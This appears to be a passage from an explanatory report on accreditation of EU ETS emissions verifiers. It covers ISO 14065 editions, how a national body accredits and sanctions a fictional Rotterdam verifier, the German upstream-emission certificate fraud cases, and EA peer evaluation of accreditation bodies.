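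Verifiers should therefore work to the 2020 edition of ISO 14065, together with ISO/IEC 17029:2019, and NABs to the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011. This is the most sensible reading and follows the Commission's guidance. A verifier that meets the 2020 edition of ISO 14065 can still claim the presumption for that edition's general requirements, because they come from ISO/IEC 17029, which the Commission has cited. The 2020 edition creates no presumption for the environmental requirements that ISO added, so the NAB has to check the matching duties in the AVR directly.

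A lawyer could argue that the 2013 edition applies instead. In its 2012 note, the Commission explained that Annex II identifies ISO 14065 by its exact title. ISO changed that title in 2020, but the wording of Annex II still matches the old one. The Commission has amended the AVR three times since ISO/IEC 17029 appeared without correcting this. It revised Annex II in 2024, but the draft, *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2024), changes only two procedural points and not the description of the standard. The argument would probably make little difference to a verification, because the AVR's own rules on site visits, errors and opinions apply under either edition. It could matter more to a firm that loses its accreditation over a requirement found only in the newer edition.

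The United Kingdom avoided this uncertainty when it left the EU system. Its version of the AVR, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067, ANNEX II* (2018), specifies EN ISO 14065:2013, so British verifiers know which edition applies. ISO has since replaced that edition, and the government would have to amend the law to adopt the newer one.

The EU's approach makes updates easier, provided that the Commission keeps its references current. When the Commission published references to new editions of three related greenhouse gas standards in December 2020, it kept the old references valid until July 2022 so that firms had time to adapt. Biobanks, however, had to wait years for a reference to their standard. According to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/375* (2026), CEN prepared the standard in 2020, but the Commission did not publish its reference because it lacked an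 Annex Z, which links a standard's clauses to EU legal requirements. CEN added the annex in 2024, and the Commission published the reference in February 2026.

These delays result partly from public control. If every new edition of a standard automatically created a presumption of conformity, a private committee could weaken a requirement and NABs across Europe would have to accept the change. The Commission's review prevents this, but the people who apply the rules cannot always wait for it, and they may use different editions in the meantime.

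The Commission can also write a requirement into the AVR itself. In 2020 it did this by requiring verifiers to review their management systems and carry out internal audits at least once a year, no more than 15 months apart. ISO cannot relax that rule by revising a standard. Anyone can read the rule for free, but the Commission's guidance notes omit the full text of the standards for copyright reasons, so a cement plant that wants to know everything its verifier had to prove must buy the standards.

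## How accreditation is granted, monitored and withdrawn

Suppose a few engineers in Rotterdam start a verification firm called Maasveld. They want to verify emissions reports from power stations and cement plants, along with the data behind those plants' free allowances. They apply to RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, for accreditation in activity groups 1b (combustion of any fuel), 6 (cement and other minerals) and 98 (free-allowance data). RvA must judge whether Maasveld is competent before the firm has signed any reports, and then keep checking it for as long as the certificate lasts.

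### The application and the assessment team

Before the assessment starts, Maasveld has to send RvA its procedures, a description of its quality management system and its records on impartiality. It must also provide the competence criteria for its staff and show how well each person meets them. Article 47 of the AVR requires the NAB to plan the assessment around the complexity of the requested scope and where the firm intends to work, so an applicant with clients in six countries can expect a longer assessment than one that works only in Rotterdam.

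RvA then appoints a team under a lead assessor. The team needs someone who knows how plants in the relevant activity groups monitor their emissions, and someone who knows the national legislation and guidance. Because Maasveld wants accreditation for group 98, the team also needs someone who understands the rules on free allowances. RvA can add technical experts, such as a kiln engineer who has never assessed a verifier. The lead assessor directs the experts' work and takes full responsibility for it.

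Assessors must know how to audit data, but Article 59 accepts "access to a person" with that knowledge as an alternative to training. An assessor without the training could therefore qualify if a colleague has the knowledge. This is surprisingly lenient for the skill assessors most need to have themselves, since European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) describes EU ETS verification in EA-6/03 as closer to auditing data than to auditing management systems.

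### Reading files and watching verifications

The team reads Maasveld's documents, visits its office and watches its staff at work. At the office, the team examines a sample of past verification files. Each file should show how the verifier planned the job, what evidence it collected and why it decided that any remaining errors were too small to matter. EA wants assessors to follow a file from beginning to end and to check the competence records of the people who worked on it.

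In witnessing, an assessor accompanies the verifier's staff to a plant and observes them without interfering. The assessor can see whether an auditor asks for a weighbridge's calibration record or takes the plant manager's word that it has been calibrated, a difference that might not show in the verifier's file.

The auditors know they are being watched, however, and have usually known the date for weeks. Witnessing is therefore better evidence of their competence than of their usual practice. The files cover routine work, but the verifier wrote them itself.

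RvA can't witness every kind of verification, so Annex F of EA-6/03 sorts the activity groups into nine clusters with similar competence requirements. Combustion shares a cluster with pulp and paper, and oil refining shares one with bulk chemicals. Group 6, which includes cement, and group 98 each have their own cluster. The NAB must witness at least one verification in each of a firm's clusters during an accreditation cycle, which lasts up to five years. It must also review at least one file from every activity group.

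Within those limits, the NAB chooses according to risk. EA lists factors such as the firm's experience, the number of its auditors and offices, its work in other Member States, the complexity of its clients' plants and feedback from competent authorities. A NAB that departs from the cluster rule must justify and document its decision.

The clusters keep costs down but leave some kinds of site work unobserved. RvA could watch a verifier at a refinery and never see it at an ammonia plant, because both belong to the same cluster. RvA would still have to read a file from each activity group, but a file is weaker evidence than direct observation of how the verifier's staff behave on site.

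A new firm has no clients, so the NAB has no verification to witness. EA-6/03 allows the NAB to accredit such a firm after an office assessment that includes a check of its staff's competence, for example through interviews. Maasveld must then announce its verifications early enough for RvA to watch one of its first jobs in each cluster. If the assessors find breaches in those jobs, RvA may start to suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

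Accrediting a new firm before witnessing its work fits awkwardly with the AVR, because Article 48 includes witnessing in the assessment and makes no exception for new firms. But otherwise Maasveld could start only by staging practice verifications that no plant needed. The drawback is that its first clients hire a firm that no accreditor has seen at work.

### Findings, decision and certificate

Suppose the assessors find that Maasveld's procedures don't require auditors to record why they considered a sample of fuel invoices large enough. They also find no evidence that a particular auditor understands the free-allowance rules. They report both as non-conformities, and RvA sets a deadline for a response. Maasveld rewrites the procedure and sends the auditor on a course. If RvA doubts that this is enough, it can ask for proof or make another visit.

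The people who decide on the application must not have taken part in the assessment, but Article 59 requires them to know the subject well enough to evaluate it. If they approve, RvA issues a certificate valid for at most five years.

European co-operation for Accreditation's *Guide on the content of the accreditation certificate for verifiers* (2021) recommends that the certificate state the verifier's scope and its dates of issue and expiry, in English as well as the national language. It also notes that a NAB may limit accreditation to part of an activity group. For example, RvA could accredit Maasveld for cement and lime but not glass, which would be sensible if none of its auditors has worked with a glass furnace.

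Article 76 of the AVR requires each NAB to keep a public database of its verifiers, listing the scope and expiry date of each accreditation and any sanctions. The operator of a cement plant in Ireland can therefore check that a Dutch verifier is still in good standing before signing a contract.

### Five years of checks

RvA must carry out its first surveillance within 12 months of issuing the certificate and repeat it every year. Each surveillance includes an office visit and witnessing. Before the certificate expires, RvA reassesses the firm and confirms that its own witnessing has covered every cluster and its file reviews have covered every activity group.

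The timetable below shows the minimum for Maasveld. It assumes that Maasveld starts without clients, finds work in all three clusters in its first year and keeps its scope unchanged, and that the reassessment also counts as the fifth year's surveillance. A special rule in EA-6/03 for groups 1a and 1b requires the yearly combustion file.

| Stage | Office visits | Witnessed verifications | Files reviewed |
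|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 1 | 3 (combustion, cement, free-allowance data) | 1 (combustion) |
| Year 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 (combustion, cement) |
| Year 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 (combustion, free-allowance data) |
| Year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 (combustion) |
| Year 5, reassessment | 1 | 1 | 1 (combustion) |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A firm that already had clients would normally undergo the three cluster witnessings before accreditation and at least one witnessing in every later year. A large firm would need more than the minimum, because Article 50 requires the NAB to witness a "representative number" of its staff.

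If Maasveld had 30 plants as clients, it would verify 150 annual emissions reports in five years, as well as reports on free-allowance data. RvA could meet the minimum by watching seven of these verifications and reading the files of seven more, so it would examine fewer than one in ten. That is probably enough to tell whether the firm has sound procedures and capable people, but RvA would be unlikely to catch an isolated bad verification.

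The scope can change during the five years. To add an activity group, Maasveld has to document its competence, and RvA has to review at least one file. If the group belongs to a new cluster, RvA must also witness a verification. If there is nothing yet to review or witness, the same exception applies as in an initial assessment.

Adding a group to an existing accreditation can take little work. ČIA's *Informacni dopis EU ETS 2* (2025), a letter from the Czech accreditation body, estimates that the body needs at least 12 hours to assess an EU ETS-accredited verifier that wants to add group 1c, which covers fuel suppliers' reports. EA's list of clusters dates from 2022 and does not include group 1c, which the Commission created in 2024.

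A verifier can also lose a group by doing no work in it. If Maasveld verifies no cement or other mineral plant during the cycle, RvA must remove or suspend group 6 no later than the reassessment, unless the firm can show in another way that it has kept up its skills.

Under Article 52, RvA can carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time, so it doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled visit if something goes wrong. Maasveld must tell RvA immediately about significant changes, such as the departure of its only auditor who understands cement kilns.

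### The exchange with the regulator

Nearly everything RvA learns during these checks comes from Maasveld. The firm writes the files, employs the people RvA interviews and knows which verifications RvA will watch. The competent authority, by contrast, receives reports from many plants and verifiers and can compare them. Its feedback is RvA's main evidence from outside the verifier, and the AVR sets up a yearly exchange to share it.

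Suppose Maasveld wins a contract with the Irish cement plant. The exchange between Maasveld, RvA and Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then follows a fixed calendar for most of the year:

- By 15 November, Maasveld tells RvA which plants it will verify, when, with which staff and whether each site visit will be physical or virtual.
- By 31 December, RvA sends the EPA a work programme listing the verifiers that it has accredited and that plan to work in Ireland. The programme includes the expected dates of verifications and the plants where RvA intends to witness one. RvA sends any changes by 31 January.
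- By 1 June, after the plants have submitted their reports, RvA provides a management report. It summarises the results of surveillance and describes new accreditations, changes of scope, complaints and RvA's response to information from the authority.

In return, the EPA must report to RvA at least once a year, although the AVR sets no date. It passes on its findings from checking emissions reports and inspecting plants, and any complaints about the verifier. If it has asked for Maasveld's internal file on a verification, it also shares its assessment of that file.

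RvA must handle any breach reported in this feedback as a complaint. Within three months, it must give Maasveld a chance to comment, decide whether the complaint is valid, act on it and tell the EPA what it did. Plants and other interested parties can also complain, with the same deadline.

Distance makes it harder for RvA to follow up on a problem in Ireland. It can ask INAB, the Irish accreditation body, to carry out surveillance there on its behalf, but RvA remains responsible for the result. If INAB finds a breach, RvA must tell it how Maasveld resolved the problem and whether there was a sanction.

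The quality of the regulator's own checks limits how good the exchange can be. According to the European Commission, only five countries reported non-conformities by verifiers in the exchange for 2024. They reported 50 in all, including 23 in Croatia and 17 in Finland. All of them except Bulgaria had analysed at least 95% of installations' reports in detail.

However, another 11 countries analysed at least 95% of reports in detail and reported no non-conformities. Their verifiers may have done better work, or their authorities may have settled problems informally or looked mainly for mistakes by the plants. Of the nine countries that analysed a smaller share, only Bulgaria reported any. If a regulator analyses only 5% of reports and raises no problems, the accreditor learns very little about its verifiers.

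### Suspension, reduction and withdrawal

Article 54 of the AVR gives a NAB discretion over ordinary failings but requires it to act on serious ones. RvA may suspend Maasveld's accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it if the firm fails to meet the AVR's requirements. For a small fault, it can also leave the accreditation unchanged and ask for a correction.

RvA must suspend the accreditation or restrict its scope if Maasveld commits a serious breach, fails persistently and repeatedly to meet the requirements, or breaks RvA's specific terms. The AVR doesn't define "serious breach", so a lenient NAB could avoid this duty by calling a breach minor.

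The national accreditation body must withdraw Maasveld's accreditation if the firm does not remedy the problem that led to a suspension, if it intentionally gives false information or conceals information, or if a court finds one of its top managers or verification staff guilty of fraud. Because one auditor's fraud can end the whole firm's accreditation, managers have a strong reason to supervise their auditors. They also have a reason to keep quiet about one they catch, although concealing the fraud could itself lead to withdrawal.

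A sanction takes effect as soon as the NAB notifies the verifier. The firm can appeal, but it may lose a season's work while it waits. Its clients are affected too, because a verifier must be accredited when it issues a report. If RvA suspended Maasveld in early March, 30 plants would have a few weeks to find another verifier before the 31 March deadline. A NAB may hesitate to do that to companies that have done nothing wrong, especially in a country with few other available verifiers.

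Sanctions are rare. In 2024, NABs suspended one accreditation and reduced the scope of two, compared with a total of 111 accreditations for installations and aviation, a rate of less than 3%. Some of these actions may not have been penalties, because a NAB must also suspend or reduce an accreditation when the verifier requests it, as a firm might if it stopped verifying steelworks. The European Commission's figures do not distinguish such requests from penalties.

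Complaints are more common than sanctions, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of sanctions. Spain reported 21 complaints about verifiers in 2024, Denmark 14, Germany eight and Romania two, and all 45 were resolved within the year. Spain and Germany reported no sanctions, while France reported a reduction of scope but no complaints. Most complaints may have concerned faults that a verifier could easily correct, but without published reasons, an outsider can't tell whether the NABs were proportionate or lenient.

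### The German upstream emission cases

A scandal over German climate certificates tested a similar system of accredited firms. It arose under a German ordinance, outside the EU ETS and its AVR, but one of the bodies responsible for supervising the firms was DAkkS, which also accredits Germany's EU ETS verifiers.

German fuel suppliers must reduce the greenhouse gas emissions of the fuels they sell. From 2020 they could meet up to 1.2 percentage points of this quota with certificates for upstream emission reductions (UER), which are cuts made before the raw materials reach a refinery. A typical project stops an oil field from burning off unwanted gas.

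*Projects in the fuel sector (UERV)*, from the German Emissions Trading Authority (DEHSt), explains the procedure for fuel-sector projects. A private validation body checked a project's plan, and the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, UBA) then decided whether to approve it. Once the project was running, a verification body checked the emission reductions, including through an on-site inspection, and the developer could apply for certificates.

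In late August 2023 the UBA received an anonymous tip about one project. It checked satellite images, found that work had begun too early for the project to qualify and deleted the certificates. *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024) contains this account, which the German government gave in reply to questions in the federal parliament.

More allegations followed from October 2023. Informants questioned whether some projects existed, whether their coordinates and permits were genuine, and how anyone could have inspected sites in China during the early Covid-19 lockdowns. In May 2024 the UBA began to arrange site visits, with help from the law firm Dentons and its partner firm in China. By November it was investigating 45 projects in China and had started to reverse about a third of them. A question in another Deutscher Bundestag paper cites Dentons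 for a total of 66 UER projects in China.

The firms that were supposed to check the projects also came under suspicion. According to *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*, from the Umweltbundesamt (UBA), Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of inspection bodies on suspicion of joint commercial fraud, for allegedly deceiving UBA staff about whether projects existed or qualified. An investigation is not a finding of guilt. The UBA refused the eight projects' applications for certificates, which covered about 215,000 tonnes of CO2, because of irregularities.

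Estimates of the damage differ. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany suspects serious environmental crime*, the broadcaster ZDF alleged that more than a quarter of the projects were fake and valued the suspect schemes at more than EUR 600 million. The members of parliament who questioned the government cited EUR 1.125 billion, a figure ZDF had attributed to the prosecutors. The government replied that the damage could not be calculated from the market value of all the suspect certificates, because the UBA could reclaim many of them or had not yet released them.

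#### What DAkkS did and could have done

DEHSt explains that the UBA complains to DAkkS if it finds that an inspection body has not followed the standards for its accreditation. After serious or repeated violations, the UBA can ask DAkkS to review the accreditation. It can also cancel the body's registration under the ordinance or exclude individual auditors, a power that Article 54 of the AVR does not provide. In November 2024, the government reported three proceedings against individual auditors, but its reply mentions no sanction by DAkkS against a firm.

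ZDF reported in July 2024 that prosecutors had searched three inspection bodies. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Akkreditierungsurkunde D-VS-18709-01-00* (2024) shows that one of them held a certificate valid until February 2029. DAkkS issued it on 20 February 2024, five months before ZDF's report and while the UBA was still receiving details of the allegations, so the certificate isn't evidence that DAkkS ignored a warning or that the firm did anything wrong. But a client can learn little from a valid certificate about suspicions that are still under investigation.

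DAkkS could have checked for fraud before the tip arrived by choosing a few Chinese projects at random and sending an assessor to witness their verification. If ZDF is right that more than a quarter of the projects were fake, a random sample of three would have had a better than even chance of including one. An inspection body would have struggled to stage a visit to a gas plant that didn't exist. Sending assessors may have been impossible during the lockdowns, but DAkkS then had reason to ask how the inspection bodies were managing their own visits.

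Assessors could have made a cheaper check at the inspection bodies' offices by comparing the coordinates and start date in a project's file with satellite images, as the UBA did after the first tip. An ordinary file review might have missed the problem, because someone who invents a project can also invent complete and tidy paperwork for it.

Once suspicions became specific, an accreditor working under the AVR could have carried out an extraordinary assessment and suspended a firm for failing to meet the requirements, without waiting for a criminal conviction. Unlike withdrawal for fraud, withdrawal for intentionally giving false information doesn't require a finding of guilt. The accreditor would still have to establish intent, and it can't search offices or seize phones as prosecutors can.

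The UBA and DAkkS were also poorly placed to correct each other. The government explained that, under the ordinance, the UBA based its approvals on the inspection bodies' reports. The UBA relied on those bodies partly because they were accredited, while an accreditor depends on the regulator to report bad work by accredited firms. The problems came to light through an informant.

The EU ETS is less exposed to fraud of this kind, because the EPA can send an inspector to a cement plant in Ireland, whereas the UBA, as a German authority, had no official powers in China. But an EU ETS regulator that reads few reports closely relies on accreditation much as the UBA did.

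## How accreditation bodies evaluate one another

RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, had its latest peer evaluation in 2025. According to EA (2026), a council of accreditation bodies decided in the first half of 2026 that RvA would keep its recognition in all ten of its fields, including verification. EA did not publish the report, so outsiders don't know what the evaluators criticised.

### The legal duty

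Article 10 of Regulation 765/2008 requires every NAB in the EU to undergo peer evaluation, and national governments must ensure that their NABs do so regularly. The evaluators use ISO/IEC 17011 to check whether the NAB meets the requirements of Article 8. Under Article 11, a NAB that passes is presumed to meet those requirements, and other countries must then accept its certificates. The European Commission has called successful peer evaluation the "corner stone" of that recognition.

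The European Parliament and Council left most of the details of peer evaluation to the one body that organises it. Article 14 allows the Commission to recognise only one such body at a time and names EA as the first. EA's agreement with the Commission must be public, and either side can end it with reasonable notice. Under Article 13, the Commission can either ask EA to write the evaluation criteria or accept existing ones.

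Article 65 of the AVR also requires EA to check that NABs follow the regulation when they accredit emissions verifiers, and to use evaluators who understand emissions trading. Article 66 repeats each government's duty to monitor its NAB and correct any failings.

### EA and its agreement

EA has 47 members, including the NABs of non-EU countries such as Türkiye, Ukraine and Algeria. Its secretariat in Paris had nine staff in 2025, according to EA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so the members' employees do most of the work. They serve as evaluators, sit on the committees and hold the elected offices. EA's president, Maureen Logghe, comes from BELAC, the Belgian NAB.

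A NAB that passes peer evaluation can sign the EA Multilateral Agreement (EA MLA), whose signatories accept one another's accreditation systems as equivalent. It signs separately for each field. By June 2026, 44 members had signed for at least one field, but only 27 for validation and verification, compared with 43 for inspection.

Verification is a small part of the system. EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026) counts 35,435 accreditations, of which 287 are for validation and verification, up from 188 in 2023. Some of those 287 have nothing to do with the EU ETS.

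The EA MLA Council (MAC) decides which NABs may sign the agreement and which may stay in it. Every EA member has one representative on the council, and the signatories vote. The Commission and the EA Advisory Board, which represents stakeholders, each send an observer. The council elects a management group of 12 people from different NABs to help run the evaluations.

### How emissions verification entered the agreement

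EA started preparing for emissions verification before the EU had common rules for verifiers. According to EA, its General Assembly added ISO 14065 to the agreement in November 2010. The Commission's first regulation on verifiers came in 2012 and required NABs to undergo peer evaluation for this work.

The MAC approved a special evaluation programme in April 2012 and April 2013, and EA trained experts at a workshop in March 2013. That August, EA signed a grant agreement with DG CLIMA, the Commission's climate department. The grant supported a two-year plan that had begun in February and covered evaluations, training, public databases of verifiers and a network of experts from the NABs.

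The first positive decisions came in October 2013, before the agreement for verification existed. The MAC created the agreement by a ballot that closed on 24 February 2014, and planned further decisions for April. EA scheduled a signing ceremony for its General Assembly in Prague on 27 and 28 May 2014, and a second in The Hague that November for NABs that passed later.

All 25 NABs that applied eventually joined. EA called the project "a great success story", but the perfect pass rate is hard to interpret. The applicants may have prepared well, and the evaluators may have made them correct their faults before the vote. EA was also under pressure to finish, because companies needed accredited verifiers and a country whose NAB failed would have had trouble providing them.

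Ireland's INAB was one of the 25, but EA's plan for the second half of 2026 includes an evaluation to *extend* INAB's recognition to validation and verification, so INAB has apparently since left the agreement for this field. It may have left because a NAB needs at least one valid accreditation in each field it applies for, and INAB had accredited no emissions verifiers in 2024.

### An evaluation from start to finish

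EA withdrew its special provisions for emissions verification in 2018, and a general procedure called EA-2/02 now covers every field. This account follows the April 2022 edition (EA, 2022). EA issued another edition in July 2025, according to its list of publications (EA, 2025), and was revising the procedure again in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

EA re-evaluates each signatory every four years, though a visit may take place up to three months early or six months late. A new signatory normally has its first re-evaluation after two years. For an established NAB such as RvA, the timetable is as follows:

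| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 months before the visit | EA's secretariat sends the team leader statistics on RvA's work |
| At least 7 months before | The secretariat appoints the other evaluators |
| 6 months before | RvA lists its planned assessments, so that the team can choose which to watch |
| At least 3 months before | RvA sends its documents, including a detailed self-assessment |
| Visit | The team works at RvA's office and watches its assessors, usually within a week |
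| Within 2 months after | The team agrees a draft report with RvA |
| 1 month later | RvA responds to the findings |
| 1 month later | The team comments on RvA's plan for correcting them |
| 1 month after the corrections are settled | The team leader submits the final report |
| About 3 weeks later | Four MAC members finish reviewing the report |
| Within 30 days of their review | The MAC decides |

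Even without delays, the decision can come about seven months after the visit.

#### The team

The secretariat picks the team leader, who proposes what expertise the team needs. Under EA's *Risk-based approach for the planning of a peer evaluation* (2022), the plan depends on the risks at each NAB, so a stable NAB with few accreditations may need less attention. Evaluators must have at least three years' experience as assessors, and the leader must also have taken part in at least three evaluations.

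Several rules limit personal ties. A team should have no more than one member from each country, and most members should not have taken part in the NAB's previous evaluation. The same person should not lead two successive evaluations of a NAB. Evaluators may not take part if their own NAB has advised or trained the NAB being evaluated on its procedures in the previous three years. RvA can object to anyone on the team. It also pays for the team's travel, hotels and meals.

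EA's model timetable for evaluating a NAB that works in every field is based on a team leader and four other evaluators. Real teams can be larger, and the one that evaluated UKAS, the British accreditation body, had 11 evaluators. EA's 17 evaluations in 2025 took 1,123 working days in total, an average of about 66 each.

#### At the office and on assessments

At RvA's office, the evaluators interview staff and read files on individual verifiers, laboratories and other applicants. EA asks them, in its *Guidance on file review during a peer evaluation process* (2026), to follow at least one file from application to decision. They can concentrate on particular steps in the other files, depending on what they find. EA doesn't expect any file to take more than four hours.

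The evaluators should choose a varied sample that includes refusals and suspensions as well as routine approvals, because a NAB that handles ordinary applications well can still struggle to refuse one. They should also consider recent complaints and the work of newly recruited staff.

The team also watches RvA's assessors at work. For each accreditation standard, it normally observes one initial assessment or reassessment, or two smaller assessments. But for verification, EA tells the team to watch the assessors only at the verifier's office, so the team would not normally go to a cement plant.

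#### Findings and corrections

On the last day, the team gives RvA a signed list of findings. A non-conformity is a failure to meet a requirement, while a comment is a milder remark about something RvA could improve. The team leader decides how to classify each finding.

RvA must work out the cause of each non-conformity and propose a correction, which the evaluators can accept or reject. If RvA and the evaluators disagree about the technical meaning of a standard, EA's technical committees can become involved (EA, 2022). If the evaluators lose all confidence in a NAB, they must alert the MAC's management group immediately, without waiting for the NAB to make corrections.

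#### The decision and its consequences

Four MAC members, at least one of whom must be an authorised evaluator, review the final report before the vote. They check whether the team followed the procedure, graded its findings reasonably and had enough evidence to accept the corrections.

The evaluators and the NAB's representatives may not vote. The MAC can vote online, but under EA (2022) it must discuss the report at a meeting if a quarter of its members abstain, vote no or ask for a discussion. If fewer do, the management group reads their comments and can still call for a discussion.

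The MAC can renew a NAB's status without conditions or require a progress report, an extra visit or an earlier re-evaluation. In serious cases, it can suspend the NAB for up to six months, usually extendable by another six, or withdraw its status. The NAB can appeal under a separate EA procedure, and EA changes the public list of signatories only if the appeal fails. Verifiers have less protection against sanctions from their own NAB, which take effect as soon as the NAB notifies them.

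The agreement does not cover accreditations that a NAB grants while it is suspended, but earlier ones remain valid. This protects good verifiers from their NAB's mistakes, but it also protects any verifier that the NAB should never have accredited.

#### What the public learns

Regulation 765/2008 requires EA to publish the "outcome" of each evaluation and each NAB to publish information on the results of its own evaluation, but in practice the public learns little. For example, in its summary of the MAC's May 2026 meeting, EA states that Croatia's HAA "remains an EA MLA signatory" and lists the fields covered. UKAS wrote that the evaluators who assessed it had noted "a few minor areas for improvement", without saying what they were.

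The full reports are confidential. After the decision, a NAB may show its report to interested parties, who must also keep it confidential. Before the NAB does so, EA removes the names of assessors and of the firms they assessed.

### From the weighbridge to the council

Suppose Maasveld, the fictional Rotterdam verifier, sends an auditor to the Irish cement plant whose report omitted 18,000 tonnes because its weighing equipment was faulty. The auditor can inspect the weighbridge, ask for its calibration record and compare the plant's weights with suppliers' invoices. She can't check every delivery, so she might miss the fault.

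If this is one of the few jobs that RvA witnesses, an assessor is standing beside the verifier. He can see whether she checks the weighbridge properly, but he isn't there to recalculate the plant's emissions. If the calibration record is false but convincing, he will probably accept it too.

An evaluator from, say, Sweden would normally watch RvA's assessor only at Maasveld's office. She can see whether he notices that a file has no calibration record and whether he accepts a weak excuse. At RvA's own office, she can check whether managers took the assessor's findings seriously. But she doesn't see the weighbridge or how Maasveld's auditor behaves there. RvA also knows in advance which assessment she will attend, so it could send its best assessor.

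The members of the MAC get even less information about the plant. The evaluators record their checks of individual files in templates that the secretariat keeps but does not give to the MAC. For the report itself, EA suggests wording such as "the file reviews confirm the description hereabove (3 cases checked)". A council member who reads that sentence cannot tell that the 18,000 tonnes are missing.

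People further from the plant can make comparisons that the auditor can't. RvA's assessor has seen how other verifiers work, and the Swedish evaluator knows how another NAB treats similar faults. The evaluator might notice, for instance, that RvA regularly accepts poor corrections, even though every verifier it accredits thinks this is normal. Peer evaluation is better suited to finding bad practices at a NAB than wrong figures at a plant.

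### Published findings and suspensions

Evaluators reported 106 non-conformities and 128 comments in their 2025 evaluations, an average of about six non-conformities per evaluation, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. But EA's totals don't separate verification from other fields or serious failures from small ones. An out-of-date certificate on a website and a failure to watch any verifications could each count as one non-conformity.

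EA's report for 2025 lists decisions on 13 NABs, all of which kept their status. Ten of the decisions covered validation and verification. The MAC can also order an extraordinary evaluation when it has doubts about a NAB. It did so for Italy's ACCREDIA, which remained a signatory for product certification.

From 2021 to 2025, EA carried out 85 evaluations and suspended one NAB, Ukraine's NAAU. The suspension began on 24 March 2021 and covered inspection and product certification (EA, 2021). *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended* reports that ILAC also suspended NAAU for inspection from its worldwide arrangement that day. The MAC lifted EA's suspension that October (EA, 2022).

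No NAB from the EU lost its status in those five years, and the one suspension did not concern verification. This could mean that NABs correct their faults during the several months the procedure allows before the vote, or that the MAC avoids sanctions. The reports would help to determine which is right, because they show how serious the original findings were and what evidence the evaluators accepted.

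### Why peers might be strict

The argument for peer evaluation is that accreditors know the work and suffer if another accreditor is weak, so they will judge one another strictly.

The first, using experienced accreditors as evaluators, is the easiest to defend. Someone who has accredited verifiers for years knows which files to check and can recognise an assessor who is reading out a checklist without understanding it. A general government inspector would need time to learn this. But few people have the necessary experience. EA had 182 authorised evaluators at the end of 2025, but for validation and verification it had only 0.56 per signatory, the lowest ratio it reported for any field. The ratio for testing was 2.69.

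That works out at about 15 evaluators for 27 NABs. If EA evaluates roughly seven NABs a year and each team needs one verification specialist, each specialist has to join an evaluation about once every two years. The workload is manageable, but EA has few people to choose from when it wants someone with no ties to a particular NAB. The group includes trainees and covers more than emissions, so the number of experienced EU ETS evaluators may be smaller.

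The second claim is only partly true. A scandal at one NAB could damage confidence in certificates from all the others, and a strict NAB may lose fees if its verifiers lose clients to firms with a more lenient accreditor. But under-reported emissions mostly harm people outside the NABs, and a Swedish NAB, for example, doesn't pay for allowances that an Irish cement plant fails to surrender.

A strict evaluation makes more work for the evaluators and their employers, who have to document the problem, argue with a colleague from another national accreditation body and possibly make a second visit. All the signatories share the benefit, so each has some reason to leave the difficult cases to someone else.

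The first two claims therefore aren't enough to show that evaluators will be strict. Their strictness also depends on professional pride and on how the MAC treats evaluators who report problems. The 106 non-conformities show that evaluators are willing to criticise, but without the reports, outsiders can't judge whether evaluators criticise the right things.

### The reciprocity objection

Evaluators may later be evaluated by the people they are judging now. A Swedish evaluator who is hard on RvA, the Dutch NAB, knows that a Dutch evaluator might visit her own NAB in two years. EA's conflict-of-interest rules cover advice, training and other services, but the 2022 procedure does not bar two NABs from evaluating each other.

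Evaluators can be strict even if the accreditation body they are evaluating may later evaluate their own. If everyone expects strict evaluations, a strict evaluator doesn't risk harsher treatment in return than a lenient one. But leniency is easier to maintain because it is more comfortable for both sides, and the people it harms can't read the reports.

EA also asks each NAB for feedback on the people who evaluated it, and uses that feedback when deciding, at least every three years, whether to reauthorise them. This can expose evaluators who are rude or badly prepared, but it also gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the NABs they evaluate.

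The working culture is friendly. In EA's *Peer evaluation*, the team leader Sergio Guzzi recalls that once the report is finished, "all things settled and friendships continue". Guzzi is also vice chair of the MAC and works for ACCREDIA, which had an extraordinary evaluation in 2025 and was due for a full one in 2026. His roles show how often the same people meet as colleagues, evaluators and representatives of the bodies being evaluated. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and he is not allowed to vote on ACCREDIA's case.

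The safeguards make it hard for two NABs to collude. Evaluators come from several countries, and any of them could report a serious problem that a teammate ignored. The team usually changes between evaluations, and four other MAC members check the report before the council votes. The May 2026 meeting had 63 participants from 41 NABs.

These safeguards do less against leniency that all the NABs share. For instance, if most NABs think it unnecessary to watch verifiers at difficult plants, a more varied team probably won't see a problem with skipping these visits either.

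EA could test the reciprocity objection with its own records. It knows who evaluated whom, how many non-conformities each team found and when each evaluator's NAB was next due for a visit. If evaluators were consistently more lenient towards NABs that would soon evaluate them, the pattern should appear in enough years of records. An outside researcher would need access to the confidential reports to check whether the findings were also less serious.

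### Who evaluates EA?

Accreditors check verifiers, EA checks accreditors, and a worldwide body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), checks EA. Global ACI took over from ILAC and a similar association, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), on 1 January 2026. It was due to re-evaluate EA in the second half of 2026.

This evaluation brings in people from other regions, who may question habits that Europeans take for granted. But it is also a peer evaluation, with similar weaknesses. In 2025, EA's members supplied evaluators to examine EA's counterparts in the Americas, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. EA's president chairs Global ACI's accreditation committee, and the chair of the MAC is vice chair of the committee responsible for Global ACI's recognition arrangement. Adding another association above Global ACI would raise the same question of who evaluates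 the body at the top.

Public authorities provide a better check, because they don't depend on other accreditors for their status. The European Commission's observer on the Multilateral Agreement Council receives the evaluation reports, so someone outside the national accreditation bodies sees the evidence. The Commission also helps pay for European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) and could end the agreement that gives EA its role.

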